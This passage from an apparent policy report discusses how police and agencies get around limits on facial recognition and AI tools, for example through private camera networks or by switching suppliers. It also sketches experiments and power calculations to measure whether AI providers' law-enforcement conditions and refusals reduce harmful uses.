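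These numbers are small for big cities over several years, which suggests that the bans reduced use, but the numbers include only the searches that came to light. It is hard to know how large the reduction was, because San Francisco's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017 and might have made few searches even without a ban. Drafters can keep police from getting around a ban by forbidding them to request or accept searches that they are barred from running themselves.

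A private organisation can weaken a local rule, as happened in New Orleans. The city limited police use of facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the limits in 2022. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had nonetheless received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras for about two years. The police hadn't bought the system, so a rule that covered only the department's purchases would not have applied to it.

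Purchasing rules work well when the city pays for a tool, because the council can refuse the money or insist on conditions. They do little about free trials, shared accounts or an officer's own chatbot, and an agency can't apply them to a tool it doesn't know about. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that 13 federal agencies did not know which outside facial-recognition systems their employees were using.

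A customer can also avoid a restriction by changing suppliers. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance, it already had other suppliers that accepted its terms. Large customers can choose the provider with the fewest conditions, so a rule that binds every buyer or every supplier should reduce a use more than one company's refusal would. The evidence from San Francisco and Austin is consistent with this, but it covers only two cities and a different technology, and nobody has tested the idea on fine-tuned language models.

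### A study of fine-tuned police products

A host could test its conditions with an experiment. Suppose it already approves report-writing tools like the one in case A and is considering whether to require integrators to keep first drafts. It could randomly assign half of its police integrators to the new condition and give the rest the ordinary terms. Eighteen months later, researchers who don't know which terms each integrator received would check what the departments do, using public-records requests and a sample of reports. The experiment would have to exclude California, where the law already requires departments to keep drafts.

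The experiment would need a lot of departments. Suppose 30 per cent would keep drafts under the ordinary terms and the condition raises this to 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need about this many departments in each group:

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

Departments that buy the same product tend to keep the same records, so ten customers of one integrator provide much less information than ten unrelated departments. If each integrator serves ten departments and the correlation between them is 0.5, the experiment needs 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many departments as it would if they were unrelated. Each group would then need about 500 departments, or 50 integrators. A single host may not have that many, so several would have to run the experiment together.

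A host could get a first real estimate of s, the probability that a refused customer finds a substitute, by following up its refusals. A year after each refusal, researchers could ask the integrator and its police customer what they are using, and confirm the answer from contracts. The host shouldn't approve case C at random for research, because people on the resulting list could be harmed.

For example, if 26 of 40 refused customers had found a substitute, the substitution rate s would be 65 per cent, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers would also need to compare the refused products with their substitutes. Suppose the refused products would have ranked 10,000 people each and the substitutes rank 8,000 each. Each refusal would then reduce the number of people ranked by an expected 10,000 − 0.65 × 8,000 = 4,800. This probably overstates the effect, because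 integrators often plan more than they deliver. Counting people also doesn't show whether the substitutes' scores are less accurate.

Refused customers may be reluctant to answer. The host could require every applicant to agree to a follow-up interview before anyone knows the decision, and an independent team could keep the answers confidential. The team could then publish totals for applications, approvals, changes and refusals. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, already reviews how 13 providers report incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It could ask for these totals as well.

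Researchers can also learn from rule changes that have already happened. OpenAI began to require approval for law-enforcement uses on 20 November 2026. A study could compare departments whose products run on OpenAI's models with departments whose products run on models with no such change, before and after that date. If the share using a product that ranks people fell from 12 to 9 per cent in the OpenAI group and rose from 12 to 14 per cent in the other, the estimated effect would be a reduction of five percentage points:

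(9 − 12) − (14 − 12) = −5

This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers must also find out which model each product uses, which many contracts don't specify, and notice when an integrator in the OpenAI group switches to a model from the other group.

OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, less than seven weeks after the approval rule took effect. If police integrators with fine-tuned products leave OpenAI that winter, the study won't be able to separate the effect of the rule from that of the end of fine-tuning. Products that rely on prompts would give a clearer test because the change doesn't affect them.
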